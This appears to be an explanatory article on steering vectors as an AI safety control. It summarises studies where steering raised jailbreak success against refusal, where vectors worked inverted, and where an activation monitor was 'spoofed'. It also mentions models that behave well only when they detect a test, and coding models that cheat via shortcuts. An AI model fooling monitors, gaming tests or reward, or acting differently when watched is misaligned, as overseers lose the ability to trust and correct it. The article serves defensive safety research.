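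Its author tested this by asking Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) and steering them towards "owl". The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in an otherwise identical sentence. The author measured how often each model answered "owl" and how well it did on five simple programming problems. The smaller models had a range of steering strengths where they gave the wrong answer but could still program. The larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl". In a follow-up with two more questions, on geography and the planets, the range again shrank with model size among the three smallest models.

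This is weak evidence for a general trend. The vector for the first question came from a single pair of words, neither of them the right answer, and the test of general ability had only five problems. The author suspects that steering towards false facts is unusually hard because larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers. That redundancy would be a form of routing around the intervention, but a poor vector would produce the same result.

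Commenters on the post suggested steering at more layers and using methods that keep activations closer to their normal range. One reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author accepted that better methods might keep pace, but argued that safety would then depend on researchers continuing to find them.

Other results don't follow the predicted trend. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector worked on Llama-3.3-70B, the same model that sometimes returns to the question while researchers steer it off topic. In Singh and Chaudhary's tests, steering alone changed 39% of verdicts in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 16% to 18% in the two smaller ones. Size therefore doesn't determine how well a model can be steered, although none of these experiments included the largest current models.

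### Vectors that weaken refusal

A standing safeguard must not cause new problems. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them harmful requests, often combined with simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training). Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of these attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

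The effect depended more on the direction of a trait's vector than on the trait's meaning. Vectors that pointed partly against the model's refusal direction made attacks more successful, and those that pointed partly along it made attacks less successful. For one jailbreak, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in all but the smallest of the six models. One of the vectors that strengthened refusal also made the models reject many harmless requests.

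Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector before adding it typically reduced the side effect by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may also depend on other directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used training to find a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, looks for the direction whose removal best preserves refusal of harmful requests. Removing that direction must also keep the steered model's answers close to those it gives with the original vector, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average attack success rate across three traits and seven kinds of attack.

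| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on average in Qwen 14B and slightly increased it in the other two models. They also resisted three kinds of attack that the researchers hadn't used in training. One of the original vectors, meant to make Llama more corrigible, or willing to accept correction, raised the success rate of attacks by 18 percentage points. CAST reduced that increase to less than 2 points.

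Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. But removing a learned direction can also make the vector promote refusal. Suppose the first coordinate measures the trait and the second measures refusal, and the original vector is (1, 0), which has no effect on refusal. Removing the direction (0.5, −0.87) leaves about (0.75, 0.43). The new vector keeps three quarters of the original effect and also promotes refusal. This could explain why attacks on the Qwen models succeeded less often with CAST than with no steering. CAST may still be a good repair, but its success doesn't prove that it only removes the harmful part.

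These failures are side effects. The vector changed refusal as well as its intended target, without the model having to compensate for anything.

### Directions that steer the wrong way

Developers often choose a steering vector because it distinguishes text that shows a trait from text that doesn't. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) show that such a vector can reliably have the opposite of the intended effect. They studied five traits, using the outputs of individual attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For some heads, activations were further along the vector when the trait was present, yet adding the vector suppressed the trait and subtracting it promoted the trait.

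A counterweight could produce this result, as Ahmad and colleagues had warned. The counterweight is active whenever the trait is present, so it detects the trait well, but increasing its activity weakens the trait. Torop and colleagues found vectors that behave this way, but didn't establish whether counterweights were responsible.

They did find a way to check a vector's sign without generating any text. They steer one head and measure how the outputs of later heads move along those heads' own vectors for the same trait:

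response = average change along the later head's vector / its normal standard deviation.

If steering one way moves a later head by 2 and the head's normal standard deviation is 4, the response is 0.5. Adding an ordinary vector usually gives positive responses, while adding an inverted one usually gives negative responses, as if the trait had become weaker. The researchers used this test to decide which vectors to reverse in an existing steering method, and results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

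An inverted steering vector pushes activations the wrong way, so increasing its strength would make the problem worse. A developer who saw a trait grow while trying to suppress it might attribute this to resistance, when the remedy is to reverse the vector's sign.

A direction that detects a behavior well can still be a poor means of controlling it. In Wu and Tang's coding experiments, using the "shortcut" direction to adjust the reward reduced cheating much more than projecting it out of the activations. Donnelly and colleagues found a direction that steered well but detected poorly. Developers therefore need to test detection and control separately.

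### From single answers to conversations and agents

Most steering experiments measure one answer at a time, but a safeguard would have to work over long conversations and while a model acts as an agent. Herbster and colleagues tested conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. The intended traits lasted throughout, but steering every token by the same amount made the model repeat itself more. In the ten-turn conversations, its answers also gradually became less coherent, which a test of single answers wouldn't have shown.

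They also tested the honesty vector on agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The vector came from conversations about past mistakes, so this is encouraging evidence that steering can carry over from chat to agents.

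The target method's larger effect in the game may partly reflect worse play. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The judge preferred the mirror method's answers about 42% of the time, so that method's smaller effect in the game is probably a better measure of added honesty.

The damage from the target method shows how the size of the push can change between settings. On ordinary requests, many of Llama's activations lay near the boundary or on the dishonest side, even though nothing dishonest was happening. The target method therefore gave them a large, unnecessary push, like the activation that moved from 3.9 to 7 in the example. The mirror method gave them a much smaller one. An agent reads and writes code, error messages and the output of other programs, any of which could shift its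 activations in a similar way. A steering strength that suits conversation could then be too high for one step of a task and too low for another.

Behaviour can also fail to carry over from chat to agent tasks. Donnelly and colleagues' model wrote its symbol in 99.9% of answers to MMLU questions but in at most 6.3% of answers on two sets of agent tasks, even when the system prompt told it that it was in an evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar format of the agent tasks. The result concerns a trained habit rather than a vector, but a developer who tuned a vector to suppress the symbol on MMLU would learn little about the agent tasks.

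### What a dependable control would need

Developers should test steering in the setting where they plan to use it, at many strengths, including negative ones, which would expose an inverted vector. At each strength, they should measure how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, how well the model does its ordinary work and how often attacks succeed. On some tasks, there may be no strength that controls the behaviour without unacceptable damage.

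Average results on single answers aren't enough to judge steering on long tasks. Suppose steering reduces the chance of a harmful action from 5% to 1% per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps falls only from 99% to 63%. The figure could be lower if the agent notices and corrects its errors, or higher if one bad action leads to others. Developers can find out only by running complete tasks with the steering on.

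Developers should also look for other routes to the same behaviour. Conditional co-ablation can help them find backup components. If a new direction computed from the steered model still controls the behaviour, they need to steer against it and the original direction together, then measure the side effects again, because the combination may do damage that neither causes alone.

Developers can't tell from activations alone whether steering has worked. The target method moves every activation it edits to the honest side of its boundary, so a monitor that checks that direction immediately afterwards will report honesty even if the model is still lying. Torop and colleagues call this "spoofing", because it creates the signal of a trait whether or not the behaviour changes. Behavioural tests can also mislead, since a model may behave well only because it detects the test. Developers still need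 those tests, but activations elsewhere in the network can help explain the results.

Developers would need to retest a steering vector after any further training. Ordinary fine-tuning can restore refusal after researchers have edited it out of the weights, so it might also undo the effect of steering. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector kept working on fine-tuned versions of Llama, but that doesn't guarantee a vector will work after other updates. Developers would need to repeat the dose measurements, including those for side effects, because training can change the refusal mechanism even if it doesn't change the vector's intended effect.

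Steering needs a second safeguard that fails for different reasons. If steering misses 10% of harmful actions and an independent check misses 10% of those that remain, only 1% get through. But if the check relies on the same internal direction as steering, it may miss the same cases, and up to 10% could still get through. A better second safeguard would examine the agent's actions from outside the model or limit what the agent can do without approval, since neither depends on whether a steering vector still works.
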